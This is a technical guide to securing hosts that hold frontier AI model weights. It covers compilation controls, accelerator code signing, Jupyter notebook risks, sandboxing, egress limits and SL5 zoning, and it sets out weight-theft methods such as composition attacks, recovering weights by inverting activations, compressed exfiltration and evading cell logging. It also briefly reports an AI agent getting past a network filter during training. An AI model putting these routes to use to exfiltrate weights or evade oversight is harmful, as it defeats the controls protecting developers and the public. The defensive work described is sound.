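### Compiling in a separate process

If researchers need new shapes during a run, the team could move compilation into a separate process under a different account. The training process would send source code to this compile service and read the compiled files from a folder it can't write to. The service would need a C compiler and perhaps a GPU for autotuning, but no access to the weights or the outside network.

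A separate compilation service keeps the compiler away from the weights and records all the source code it compiles, but it doesn't make the result trustworthy. An intruder inside the training process could send it malicious source and get back a file that the host accepts. Santa has the same problem when it approves whatever a trusted compiler writes. It would be much safer for the service to accept only graphs made from a fixed list of tensor operations and generate the source itself, but the team would have to build most of that system. For a host that reads frontier weights, it's probably easier to fix the tensor shapes in advance.

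### Running without compilation

PyTorch can run a model with the GPU kernels included in its installed libraries, and vLLM's `--enforce-eager` option turns off torch.compile. The host then needs no compile cache.

Doing without runtime compilation makes jobs slower. When PyTorch's developers announced torch.compile in 2022, they reported that it made training 43% faster on average across 163 open-source models on NVIDIA's A100. The hardware and software have changed a lot since, so a team should measure its own model. The gain on a single operation can be smaller. In vLLM's log, the best autotuned version of one matrix multiplication took 0.0130 milliseconds and the standard library version took 0.0160, a saving of about 19%. Losing even that much would be very expensive in a frontier training run, but it hardly matters for a short evaluation or a debugging session.

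Handwritten Triton code still compiles while the job runs even if torch.compile is turned off, and the driver may still translate PTX if a library contains no machine code for the installed GPU. Libraries built for that exact GPU avoid the PTX translation, and setting `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1` during a test will reveal any that still need it.

### Signed code on the accelerator

All these remedies depend on software on the host, so an intruder who takes over the host can bypass them. Thiergart and colleagues address this in their draft SL5 standard with control SI-7(15), "Code Authentication". Inside Weight Enclaves, the accelerator itself must verify a cryptographic signature before it runs any code, including its firmware and the compiled operations that make up a workload. A GPU kernel newly generated by torch.compile would fail this check unless a trusted service had signed it first.

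The draft also requires the organisation to prevent a compromised host from misusing approved workloads to steal data. Checking each operation separately isn't enough, because an intruder may combine harmless ones into what the draft calls a composition attack.

A simple case shows the problem. Suppose the accelerator holds a secret weight matrix *W* and accepts two signed operations. One multiplies an input matrix *X* by *W*, and the other copies a result to the host. A model needs both. But if the host supplies the identity matrix *I* as the input, the result is

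*I* × *W* = *W*

and the second operation delivers the weights. Every piece of code had a valid signature.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible answers. The first is task-sequence verification, in which the accelerator's firmware accepts operations only in an approved order. Their example is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that doesn't trust the host's processor. Its developers tested it with Llama 2 and Llama 3 and reported little overhead. In the matrix example, the firmware would block copying the result to the host straight after the multiplication, because the approved sequence continues with the next layer. But the sequence has to be known in advance, so each new compilation would need a new approval. The method also needs firmware that only the manufacturer can supply.

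The second answer is to allow only fused GPU kernels that somebody has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. If one GPU kernel took in a user's tokens, ran the entire model and returned only the next token, the host could neither insert an identity matrix nor read an intermediate result. An organisation could do this without the manufacturer's help. The draft says that it may make the organisation's own work more complex, which is probably an understatement. torch.compile fuses operations for speed and leaves many separate pieces, as in the vLLM example, so a team would have to write much larger GPU kernels and then verify that they do not leak data.

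Current commercial accelerators fall short of the SL5 requirements, according to the March 2026 draft. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's processor instead of the accelerator, and manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Current products also have no built-in protection against composition attacks, so an organisation that chose to allow only verified fused GPU kernels would have to enforce that restriction itself. Blackwell's protection may keep out an intruder who controls the rest of the host, but it does little against one who controls the training process, which has to be inside the protected area to use the GPU.

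The draft advises organisations to ask manufacturers for accelerators that refuse unapproved GPU kernels, and to do so while the chips are still being designed, because such features take years to develop. Until these accelerators are available, a company can claim that it checks the kernels its software loads, but not that its accelerators refuse all others.

### Checking a host

The team should start with a copy of the weight-reading host that has worthless weights, no compilers and the signed bundle in place. This command lists any files that a job has added to the usual caches since the team created `start-marker`:

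```sh
find "$TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR" ~/.triton ~/.nv \
    -type f -newer start-marker
```

The list should be empty after a full run, but it can miss new code that NVRTC and JAX keep in memory, so the team should also trace program starts and requests for executable memory.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run the job with its normal shapes | Finishes, with no compiler starts and no new files |
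| Use an input shape outside the approved range | Stops or runs uncompiled, as the team decided |
| Change one byte of a cached GPU kernel, then of a generated Python file | The host refuses both |
| Start the job with `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` or `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER` set | The launcher clears the variable or refuses the job |
| Compile a harmless library elsewhere, copy it to `/tmp` and load it from Python | The file system refuses |
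| Send a harmless unsigned GPU kernel straight to the driver from an approved script | Runs on current hardware |

The team should record the last result as a failure of SI-7(15). The test is still worth repeating with each new accelerator generation because it directly checks the manufacturer's claims about code signing.

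## Controlling Jupyter servers and notebooks

Signing works for code that is finished before the job starts. Much research begins in a notebook, where a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them, looks at the result and writes a few more. Jupyter, the best-known open-source notebook software, is designed to run code that nobody has reviewed yet, so a team mainly has to decide which machines can run notebooks.

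### How a cell runs

A notebook is made up of cells, each holding a piece of code or text. Project Jupyter's *Architecture* describes the notebook kernel as a separate process that runs the code, with the Jupyter server passing messages between it and the browser. When a researcher runs a cell:

1. The browser sends the cell's text to the Jupyter server.
2. The server passes the text to the notebook kernel.
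3. The notebook kernel executes it with the rights of its user account and keeps the variables in memory for the next cell.
4. The output goes back through the server to the browser.

The server starts the notebook kernel when the researcher opens a session, and the kernel may then run for days. A binary allowlist checks the Python interpreter only when the kernel starts. Each cell is then sent as a message to the running kernel, so the allowlist does not check the cell's code.

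The server also lets users upload files and open a terminal. The approved Python interpreter reads an uploaded script as data, and the terminal opens an approved shell, so there is no new binary to check against the allowlist unless a user tries to run their own compiled program.

Linux's `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` flag can't separate good cells from bad ones either, because a notebook kernel that followed it would have to refuse every cell.

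### What the saved notebook leaves out

A notebook file contains code, notes and outputs, so it looks like a record of the session. But it holds only the latest text of each cell. Take a notebook with three cells:

```python
# Cell 1
path = "/data/public/sample.pt"

# Cell 2
data = torch.load(path)

# Cell 3
plot(data)
```

Suppose the researcher changes the path in cell 1 to point to a confidential file, runs all three cells, then restores the old path without rerunning the cell. The saved notebook now shows a public path above a plot of confidential data. The researcher could also run a cell that copies a file and then delete the cell, which would leave the copy in place with no trace in the notebook of the code that made it.

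Jupyter numbers cells in the order they run, so a gap in the numbers may suggest that a cell is missing. However, the numbering restarts whenever the notebook kernel restarts, and anyone who can edit the file can change the numbers.

A notebook's kernel can run code that never appears in the notebook. Several programs can connect to one kernel at the same time and share its variables, and according to Project Jupyter's *Messaging in Jupyter*, any of them can send it code to execute. A reviewer who signs a notebook file therefore approves its text but learns little about what the session did.

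marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter, stores notebooks as ordinary Python files and automatically updates cells that depend on a changed one. This makes the file easier to review, but it doesn't provide a history of the code that ran.

### Jupyter's "trust" signature approves no code

Jupyter has its own signature system, which is easy to confuse with code signing. Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter notebook server* explains that when a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from the notebook's contents and a secret key, then stores the signature in a database that only that user can write to.

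The signature controls how Jupyter displays a notebook's saved output, which can contain HTML and JavaScript that could be used to attack the viewer. Jupyter shows such output in full only if the current user produced it. Otherwise it removes the risky parts of the HTML and doesn't run the JavaScript.

A user can still run the Python cells in an untrusted notebook. A notebook can be trusted without review by anyone other than the user, and an intruder who takes over the account can produce trusted notebooks too. Opening only trusted notebooks is therefore a sensible rule for browser safety, but it doesn't show that the code is fit to run near model weights.

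### Exposed servers and real attacks

Bitsight's internet scan, *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint*, lists about 7,500 observations of JupyterHub, Jupyter's multi-user server. About 60% match CVE-2026-33709, a flaw that could redirect users to another website, so many of these servers were probably missing an update. The scan shows that people can reach the servers over the internet, but it doesn't show whether they can get in without a login.

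The best recent evidence of attacks comes from the Python notebook marimo, whose terminal had a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server open a shell without logging in. After the flaw became public on 8 April 2026, the security company Sysdig set up vulnerable decoy servers. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that an attacker broke in 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. In a later session, the attacker took fake cloud credentials in under three minutes.

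This was one attacker on a set of decoys, so it can't show how common such attacks are. But the attacker went straight for passwords and keys and installed nothing, which left an allowlist with no malware to block. The attacker took the credentials about 12 minutes after first breaking in, so a quick response to an alert could have prevented the theft. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a later case in which an attacker who exploited marimo reached an SSH bastion, a gateway for logging in to other machines, in eight seconds, too quickly for a person to respond.

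### When opening a notebook is enough

Jupyter's developers originally designed it for one person on one computer. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of Jupyter's bugs, found that it now has many common web application weaknesses. One is cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's content run JavaScript in the viewer's browser. This is especially serious in Jupyter because the page can send code to the notebook kernel, so a script that takes over the page may also be able to run Python.

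Several flaws disclosed in 2026 worked roughly this way:

- In JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, a saved notebook could display a deceptive button that ran code after one click. The user didn't have to run a cell, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.
- HTML in a saved notebook could run code in the notebook kernel when Jupyter Server converted the notebook for viewing. Debian's *CVE-2026-44727* gives version 2.20 as the fix.
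- Google's Vertex AI software for Python could run a script hidden in a dataset or a model's evaluation results when somebody viewed them in a notebook. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-2472* lists the affected versions.

The last flaw is a particular concern for AI research because researchers routinely open evaluation results, and few would think of them as code.

Having a cloud company host the notebooks doesn't remove the problem. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes a flaw in Google's hosted notebooks that let an attacker create a notebook machine, name somebody else as its user, and steal that person's access token if they opened it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026) lists the flaw as present from July 2025 to January 2026. Google has fixed it, but a notebook that runs with a researcher's full identity is still a valuable target.

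### Where notebooks can run

A host that reads model weights should not have a Jupyter server. The draft SL5 standard also bans interactive coding in its Weight Enclaves. The ban must also cover notebook kernels, because some code editors can start a kernel without a Jupyter server, and a Jupyter server on one machine can use a kernel on another. The team should leave Jupyter, marimo and `ipykernel` (the package that provides Jupyter's Python kernel) out of the signed bundle and block incoming connections that could reach a notebook kernel.

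On research machines that can't read the weights, a reasonable setup is:

1. **Use one central login.** JupyterHub can start each user's server and pass traffic to it. The firewall should block direct connections to those servers. The login software needs prompt updates too, as Project Jupyter's *Security releases of JupyterHub, Auth0, LTI authenticators* (2026) shows: one of the fixes was to the email check in a login plugin.
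2. **Give each user an isolated container.** Separate folders on a shared machine aren't enough. Shodan's *CVE-2026-5422* describes a flaw in Jupyter Server 2.17.0 that could let users read and change files in neighbouring folders with similar names.
3. **Turn off terminals and extension installation.** Setting `ServerApp.terminals_enabled` to `False` removes the terminal. Users can still run shell commands from a cell, but those will appear in the cell log.
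4. **Issue credentials that expire within hours.** They should cover only the data for the current project and never the weights. Ending a session must also cancel its login cookies. In one flaw, recorded in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-40934 (GCVE-0-2026-40934)* (2026), old cookies still worked after a password reset.
5. **Log every executed cell** from inside the notebook kernel, and send the log to another machine.

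Administrators need to test the extension rule in the third step as well as configure it. According to Project Jupyter's *Security releases*, JupyterLab didn't correctly enforce its allowlist for extensions before version 4.5.7. According to GitLab's advisory database, this flaw matters where an administrator has disabled notebook kernels and terminals or moved them to other hosts, because users should then have no other way to install packages on the server.

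AI agents that work in notebooks need the same login and logging controls as people. In November 2026, the vulnerability listing *Jupyter MCP Server <= 1.0.2* reported that a program that connects agents to Jupyter had management functions that required no login.

### How to log every cell

A log on the Jupyter server would miss code that another program sends directly to the notebook kernel. Logging inside the notebook kernel covers both routes. IPython, the software that runs Python cells in Jupyter, can call a function before each cell:

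```python
def record(info):
    send_to_log(info.raw_cell)

get_ipython().events.register("pre_run_cell", record)
```

Here, `send_to_log` stands for the team's own logging function. This version is useful for trying out the idea but easy to avoid, because IPython doesn't trigger this event for requests marked "silent" and a user can remove the function from within a cell.

The C audit hook from the custom Python build is a better choice. Python raises a `compile` event with the text of each cell, including silent ones. IPython first translates its shortcuts into ordinary Python, so a shell command that starts with `!` appears as a function call. The event doesn't cover the many other languages Jupyter supports, including Bash, so the team should install only the Python notebook kernel.

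The hook should let the code run only after the logging machine confirms that it has the text. A hostile cell could use native code to disable the hook, but the log would already contain that cell. Later cells might be missing, so the team should treat an active session that sends no entries as an incident.

Users also mustn't have administrator rights in the container, or they could replace the custom Python with a standard copy. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) reports Tenable's finding that 90.5% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, had left administrator access enabled on at least one notebook instance.

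The log needs protection because researchers sometimes paste passwords into cells. Ordinary error logs can also contain secrets. Jupyter Server versions before 2.21 could write login tokens into theirs, according to CraftedSignal, a site that collects security advisories.

### A notebook outside, a narrow service inside

Researchers can keep their notebooks and still work with a frontier model if the notebook stays outside and calls a small service on the weight-reading host. The service accepts requests for a few fixed operations. The notebook might send this:

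```json
{
  "model": "frontier-a",
  "text_set": "probe-12",
  "layer": 40,
  "result": "pca_2d"
}
```

The service is reviewed, signed code. It looks up each value in a fixed list, runs the model and returns plain numbers. As with a signed launcher's configuration, the request must not contain Python expressions, file paths or pickles. When researchers ask for a field that accepts a custom function, as they eventually will, the team should add a new reviewed operation instead.

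The service also has to limit how much it returns. Otherwise, somebody with a valid login could make thousands of permitted requests and combine the answers. Per-user limits aren't enough, because an intruder may have several accounts, so each model also needs a limit across all users.

### Turning a notebook into a reviewed script

If an analysis doesn't fit the service, the researcher can develop it in a notebook with a small public model, then convert it to a script for the weight-reading host:

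1. Restart the notebook kernel and run every cell from top to bottom. If the notebook depended on a deleted cell or an unusual order, it will often fail or give a different result.
2. Export the code with nbconvert, Jupyter's conversion tool. Do this in the researcher's container, because CraftedSignal lists a flaw that lets a malicious notebook write files elsewhere on the machine during some exports.
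3. Remove IPython shortcuts, such as package installations and shell commands. They depend on software that the weight-reading host shouldn't have.
4. Move values that the researcher wants to vary into a configuration file with fixed limits.
5. Send the script through the normal review and signing pipeline, and run it as a job with no interactive session.

The reviewer then approves the script that will run, so the notebook's missing history no longer matters. But the researcher must wait for a review whenever the analysis changes.

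### Plotting a frontier model's activations

Suppose a researcher wants to see how a frontier model separates true statements from false ones. The difference may show up in the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text, so the researcher wants to plot one point for each of 500 statements.

| Design | Request it permits | Result | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook on the weight-reading host | Any Python code | Anything the code can read | All the weights |
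| Service that returns raw activations | A model, layers and the researcher's own texts | Every activation at those layers | Weights, by calculation; confidential texts |
| Service that returns plot data | A model, a layer, an approved text set and a listed summary | Two coordinates per statement | Facts about the model; weights only very slowly |
| Reviewed script | An approved commit and its configuration | One file of limited size | Whatever the reviewers miss, up to the size limit |

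Raw activations are more dangerous than they look. Many steps in a model multiply an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give an output *y*. If a service reveals the input and output of the same step for enough different texts, an intruder can put the inputs side by side in a matrix *X* and the outputs in a matrix *Y*. Then

*Y* = *W* × *X*, so *W* = *Y* × *X*⁻¹

This works exactly if *X* is square and has an inverse. In practice, rounding would make the answer approximate, and the intruder would probably collect extra examples to reduce the error.

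To calculate a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the intruder needs at least 8,192 input vectors. Each token of text provides one, so a few long documents might be enough. At two bytes per number, the inputs and outputs total about 268 MB, twice the size of the matrix, so a service that returns unlimited activations could leak weights at about half the speed of an open download. If the service returned only the outputs of complete layers, the calculation would be much harder, but an intruder could still use those outputs to train an imitation.

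The plot needs much less data, because the service can reduce each statement's activations to two coordinates with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. For 500 statements, that is 1,000 numbers, or about 2 KB. At 100 plots a day, an intruder would need nearly two years to receive as many bytes as that matrix contains, even if every byte revealed something useful about it. A large model has hundreds of such matrices.

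The size limit doesn't protect small secrets. A few plots could reveal how many layers the model has, or a valuable research finding. The team therefore needs to decide who can use the service as well as how much it returns.

The plot-data service is the best choice for this researcher because they can change the colours, labels and groupings in the notebook without contacting the weight-reading host again. A different summary would need a new operation or a reviewed script. I would allow raw activations only as an exception, with a second person's approval and a strict limit on the total amount.

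### Checking the arrangement

A good first check of the logging is to run a cell that prints a unique word, delete the cell and save the notebook. The word should be in the log but not in the notebook file. The team should then repeat this with a second word, using a silent request from another program connected to the same kernel. If the second word is missing from the log, the team is logging the interface rather than the code that runs.

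Next, someone with an ordinary research account should try to open a terminal, install an unapproved extension, read a colleague's files and reach another user's server without going through JupyterHub. All four attempts should fail. After an administrator resets the account's password, a copy of the old login cookie should no longer work.

The tester should then use a research notebook to look for a way into a copy of the weight-reading host that holds worthless weights. Only the narrow service should respond. It should reject pickled objects, requests for unlisted layers and requests with extra fields, and it should stop responding when several accounts together reach the model's total limit.

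Finally, the team should search the copy for `ipykernel`, Jupyter and marimo, including inside Conda environments and container images. If the team finds any of them, it should try to start each one from the job's account. A notebook kernel that starts can run any Python code that the account can, even if no browser is connected to it.

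## Confining code that has not been approved

Signing, restricted interpreters and notebook rules control which code runs. Research machines will still run plenty of unapproved code, and an intruder may get past the checks on other hosts. Confinement limits what a process can reach, whatever code it runs. An unreviewed script that tries to steal the weights fails because it can't open the files or send them anywhere.

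### Layers of confinement on Linux

The simplest layer is a separate user account for each job, so that ordinary file permissions keep the job out of other people's files. Namespaces give a process its own view of the machine. For example, a process in a new network namespace has no outside connection until an administrator adds one. Container software relies heavily on namespaces, but all the containers on a host share its Linux kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an intruder escape from a container.

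Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. A job that cleans text doesn't need to load a driver or attach a debugger, so its filter can refuse those calls. This leaves an intruder fewer parts of the Linux kernel to attack. A filter can check simple arguments but can't read a file's name, so it can't block access to the weight files while allowing access to others.

Landlock can confine code that has not been approved. Any process can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights, as Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026). A launcher lists the folders and network ports that a job may use, applies the list to itself and starts the job. Child processes inherit the restrictions and can only add to them.

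Landlock's network rules specify ports, not addresses. A job that may use port 443 to reach the company's storage may also use it to reach an intruder's server, so a firewall has to restrict the destination. Landlock also treats the layers of an overlay file system, which containers often use, as separate from the merged folder, so a rule for one doesn't cover the other.

Older Linux kernels support fewer of these rules. Salaün's sample code drops any the running kernel doesn't support, and runs unconfined if Landlock is missing. That suits a desktop program, but near model weights the launcher should refuse to start the job instead.

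gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google created, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the job and the host. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, this program answers the job's system calls itself and makes its own calls to the host only when it needs to. Seccomp filters restrict it too, so an intruder who takes it over still can't make most calls to the host.

A small virtual machine gives the job its own Linux kernel on virtual hardware. An intruder who takes over that kernel must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

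| Layer | What it limits | Main cost | How it copes with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and namespaces | The files, processes and networks in view | Very little | The job uses the host's driver directly |
| Seccomp | System calls | Keeping the list of calls up to date | The filter has to let driver commands through |
| Landlock | Folders, ports and access to devices | Rules for each job; a recent Linux kernel | Rules allow or refuse device commands as a group |
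| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's Linux kernel | Slower system calls; some software won't run | gVisor passes supported commands to the host's driver |
| Small virtual machine | All direct contact with the host's Linux kernel | Start-up time and reserved memory | The machine usually takes a whole GPU and runs its own driver |

### Why GPUs make confinement harder

A job that uses a GPU has to send commands to the GPU's driver, a large body of code inside the Linux kernel. Most of these commands go through a single system call, `ioctl`. A filter that blocks `ioctl` stops the job, but allowing the call without restriction exposes the whole driver.

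gVisor's developers ran many GPU workloads, noted the commands they used, and allow only those. gVisor forwards them to the host's driver with few changes, so GPU work loses almost no speed, according to the developers. But they call gVisor "much less effective" against flaws in the driver itself, because an intruder can still exploit a flaw in any command that gVisor forwards.

gVisor therefore tells users to install driver updates promptly. However, each release of gVisor works only with an exact list of driver versions, so a team may have to choose between waiting for gVisor to support a security fix and running without gVisor.

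A virtual machine handles driver flaws better because the driver runs inside it, so an intruder who exploits the driver gains control of the virtual machine's Linux kernel rather than the host's. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* criticises virtual machines for slow starts and wasted memory, but this is a competitor's account and gives no measurements for training. A few seconds of start-up time are negligible in a training job that lasts for days, though they matter to an agent that runs thousands of short tasks.

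NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox keeps all its Landlock and seccomp rules when a user adds a GPU. This helps, but adding a GPU still increases the risk because the job can then reach the driver.

### Escapes from isolation

Setting up a GPU container can introduce security flaws. The container needs device files and driver libraries from the host, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds them with a helper program. The security company Wiz, which found a critical flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2024-0132), says the helper runs before the container software sets its security boundaries. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* reports that a crafted container image could use this flaw, or the related CVE-2024-0133, to escape the container. Both flaws are real, though Edera has a reason to stress the danger because it sells isolation software.

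gVisor's developers list other flaws that their design blocks, including CVE-2022-0185 in the Linux kernel and CVE-2024-21626 in runc, a program that starts containers. A team that used ordinary containers would have depended on installing the fixes in time.

Network restrictions fail too. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had got past a network filter during a training run.

These cases show that a team shouldn't rely on a single sandbox to keep unapproved code from reaching the weights. They can't be used to estimate how often a well-maintained sandbox fails, because companies rarely publish successful break-ins.

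### Whether research code can open the weight files

For protecting model weights, the choice of sandbox matters less than whether research code can open the weight files or can only send requests to a service that holds them. If a job has permission to read the weights, an intruder inside the job can read them too, even if the sandbox works perfectly.

| Design | What an intruder with arbitrary Python gains | What still protects the weights |
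|---|---|---|
| Research code opens the weight files | All the weights, ready to send | Limits on the network |
| A service on the same host holds them | The service's answers, and the weights after an escape | The sandbox, then limits on the network |
| A service on another machine holds them | The service's answers and a chance to attack its code | The service, its machine and limits on the network |

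The second design is weaker if the research code and the service share a GPU driver. The weights are in GPU memory while the service runs, so a driver flaw might expose them even to code that cannot read the weight files. Research code that needs its own GPU should run on a different machine from the service.

The service needs the same fixed operations and limits on use as the one for notebooks, so that its answers don't reveal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that attackers who take over the machines could run the model there without monitoring. He considers this much less bad than losing the weights, but still a potentially huge problem.

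RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an extreme form of this design, intended to meet SL5. The centres strictly divide their systems and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response because they allow little connectivity and their software is fixed. The fixed software would also prevent researchers from running most experiments there.

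Training and fine-tuning can't use a simple request service, because their code has to change the weights. Some research on a model's internals has the same problem. These jobs need approved code and a limit on how much data can leave.

### How long a theft takes

A limit on outbound data (egress) works without identifying the code that sends the data, so it still applies after an intruder has got past the allowlist, the signatures and the sandbox. It suits model weights because they are so large, but it would let a list of passwords through in seconds.

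Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 10 megabits per second. Assume also that the intruder can use all of it and doesn't compress the files:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds

That is about 9.3 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the chance that an intruder finishes before anyone notices:

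chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*T*

Here *p* is the chance of detection each day and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 10%.

| Situation | Transfer time | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte at 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 38% |
| Compressed to a quarter of the size | 2.3 days | 78% |
| Compressed 16 times | 14 hours | 94% |
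| Compressed 100 times | 2.2 hours | 99% |
| Four channels, each with its own limit | 2.3 days | 78% |
| 100 hosts, each with its own limit | 2.2 hours | 99% |
| A 100-gigabyte model | 22 hours | 91% |
| Compressed 16 times, with a limit of 1 megabit per second | 5.8 days | 54% |

A thief who fills the connection is easier to notice, but one who uses a tenth of it needs ten times as long. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores this trade-off because it assumes a fixed daily chance of detection.

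### How far weights can shrink

Companies compress models too, but they need the compressed copies to run efficiently, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues claim that these looser requirements make compression of 16 to 100 times possible "with minimal trade-offs".

The paper's best evidence comes from a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers reduced its weights to 1.15 bits each, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights stayed at chance after the same retraining, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original model's knowledge. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

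A larger model, Qwen2-7B, had worse results. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per number, but it also received much less retraining. The claim about 100-fold compression depends partly on Llama 3 70B, for which the researchers measured numerical error but didn't run full tests of ability.

When weights use 16-bit numbers, sixteen-fold compression is therefore a sensible planning assumption, and 100-fold is a pessimistic one. A thief gains less from further compression if the company already compresses its stored weights. For instance, going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

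Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. A hidden watermark worked better and survived further training, though it can only help trace weights after a theft.

### Detection has to be faster than the transfer

An alert is useful only if somebody, or preferably an automatic system, cuts the connection before the transfer finishes. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes 14 hours, so it could easily start and finish between daily reviews of the network logs. If an automatic block acts within an hour, the intruder gets at most 4.5 gigabytes, about 7% of the compressed copy.

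Companies can take months to notice a problem. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the company itself said that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. The incident occurred during a model evaluation and wasn't a theft of weights, but in three months a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry nearly ten uncompressed copies of a 1-terabyte model.

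A cap on the total amount of data that can leave doesn't depend on detection in the same way. Greenblatt proposes setting the cap so low that the full weights could never get out, even if an intruder controlled every server. The machines that hold the weights would send heavily compressed answers to an outer data centre, which would use a weaker model to expand them. In 2024 he estimated about a 25% chance that this would cheaply prevent theft by attackers without physical access, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

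Greenblatt says he isn't a security expert, and he is most unsure about how much text a public service needs to send. A research service that returns only scores and plots sends far less, so a cap on the total it sends should be easier to apply.

### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic is unusual in publicly describing limits on outbound data as a defence for model weights. Its controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and can block traffic if they detect unusual bandwidth use. In May 2025 Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures.

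At that time the limits were not yet low enough to do what Anthropic wanted. The company expected eventually to make it very difficult to steal weights without detection, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". It reported that setting limits had already helped by forcing staff to find out how data was leaving. It also said it might eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits would help it prepare.

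In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the limits made theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is weaker than the company's 2025 goal. The limits were still among the company's ten listed controls in August 2026, according to a security blogger's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten without revealing which six.

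Anthropic's public descriptions don't give the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Multi-terabyte weights would take longer to steal than the 1 terabyte in the example, but the limit on a busy service would probably also be higher than 10 megabits per second.

### Where to put the limit

Separate network equipment should enforce the limit, because an intruder who takes over a host can change that host's settings. The draft SL5 standard requires that hardware enforce the limit.

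The limit also has to cover all the hosts and routes together, because cloud storage, log collection, backups and remote logins can all carry data out. It has to include connections to the company's ordinary research machines. Otherwise an intruder could copy the weights to a research machine at full speed, then send them out through its faster internet connection.

Normal work should use most of the bandwidth limit. If a service needs 2 megabits per second and has a limit of 10, an intruder can use the other 8 without slowing anyone down. Large legitimate transfers, such as moving a checkpoint to another site, should go through a separate process that requires a second person's approval, so that the team doesn't have to raise the limit for everyone.

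### How confinement and allowlisting work together

The main weakness of a binary allowlist is that an approved copy of Python can run unapproved scripts. Running Python in a sandbox limits what those scripts can reach. The allowlist also blocks ready-made programs for escaping the sandbox, though a skilled intruder may be able to escape using Python alone.

Both depend on the host's Linux kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can turn them off. A limit enforced by separate equipment would still work.

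A team also has to check that both controls apply to the same machines. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes binary allowlisting as a control on employee devices and doesn't mention servers. On a server without an allowlist, the team has to rely more on confinement and the egress limit.

### Testing the confinement

The team should use a copy of the real setup with worthless weights, and run each test from an unapproved Python script unless the table says otherwise:

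| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open a weight file by its usual path, then through every other folder that leads to it | The sandbox refuses each time |
| Connect to an outside server on a port that the job may use | The firewall refuses |
| Create a new user namespace | The sandbox refuses |
| Send the GPU driver a harmless command that the job doesn't need | The filter refuses |
| Start the job on a host without Landlock | The launcher refuses |
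| Send random data out as fast as possible, first from one host and then from several | The total stays under the limit, and an automatic block stops it in time |
| Send random data at a tenth of the limit | Somebody investigates before a compressed copy could have left |
| Log in as the host's administrator and try to raise the limit | The limit doesn't change |

"In time" should mean well before an intruder could send out a compressed copy of the smallest model the team wants to protect. If several hosts together exceed the limit, it applies only to each machine separately, and the team should recalculate the transfer time from their combined speed.

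## Separating weight-reading systems from everyday experiments

Most machine learning experiments don't need frontier weights. A researcher who wants to compare two optimisers, for example, can usually start with a model small enough to train overnight. A company can therefore apply its strictest code controls only to machines that can read frontier weights, and let researchers run almost anything elsewhere. This also makes the strict controls easier to maintain, because if everybody has to debug, install packages and open notebooks on the same hosts, there are soon so many exceptions that an intruder could go unnoticed.

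The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a detailed public design for this kind of separation.

### Zones in the SL5 draft

The draft describes an SL5 Network with no connection to any outside network. It can span several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for systems that need direct access to "covered models". Each company sets the capability thresholds that determine which of its models are covered.

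| Place | What runs there | Rule for code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclave | Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability on covered models | Only tested and signed code |
| Ordinary machines in the SL5 Network | Lower-risk models and other research systems | Allowlisting, balanced against the speed of development |
| Confined machines in the SL5 Network | Unreviewed experiments, including those written by AI models | Any code, with limited privileges |

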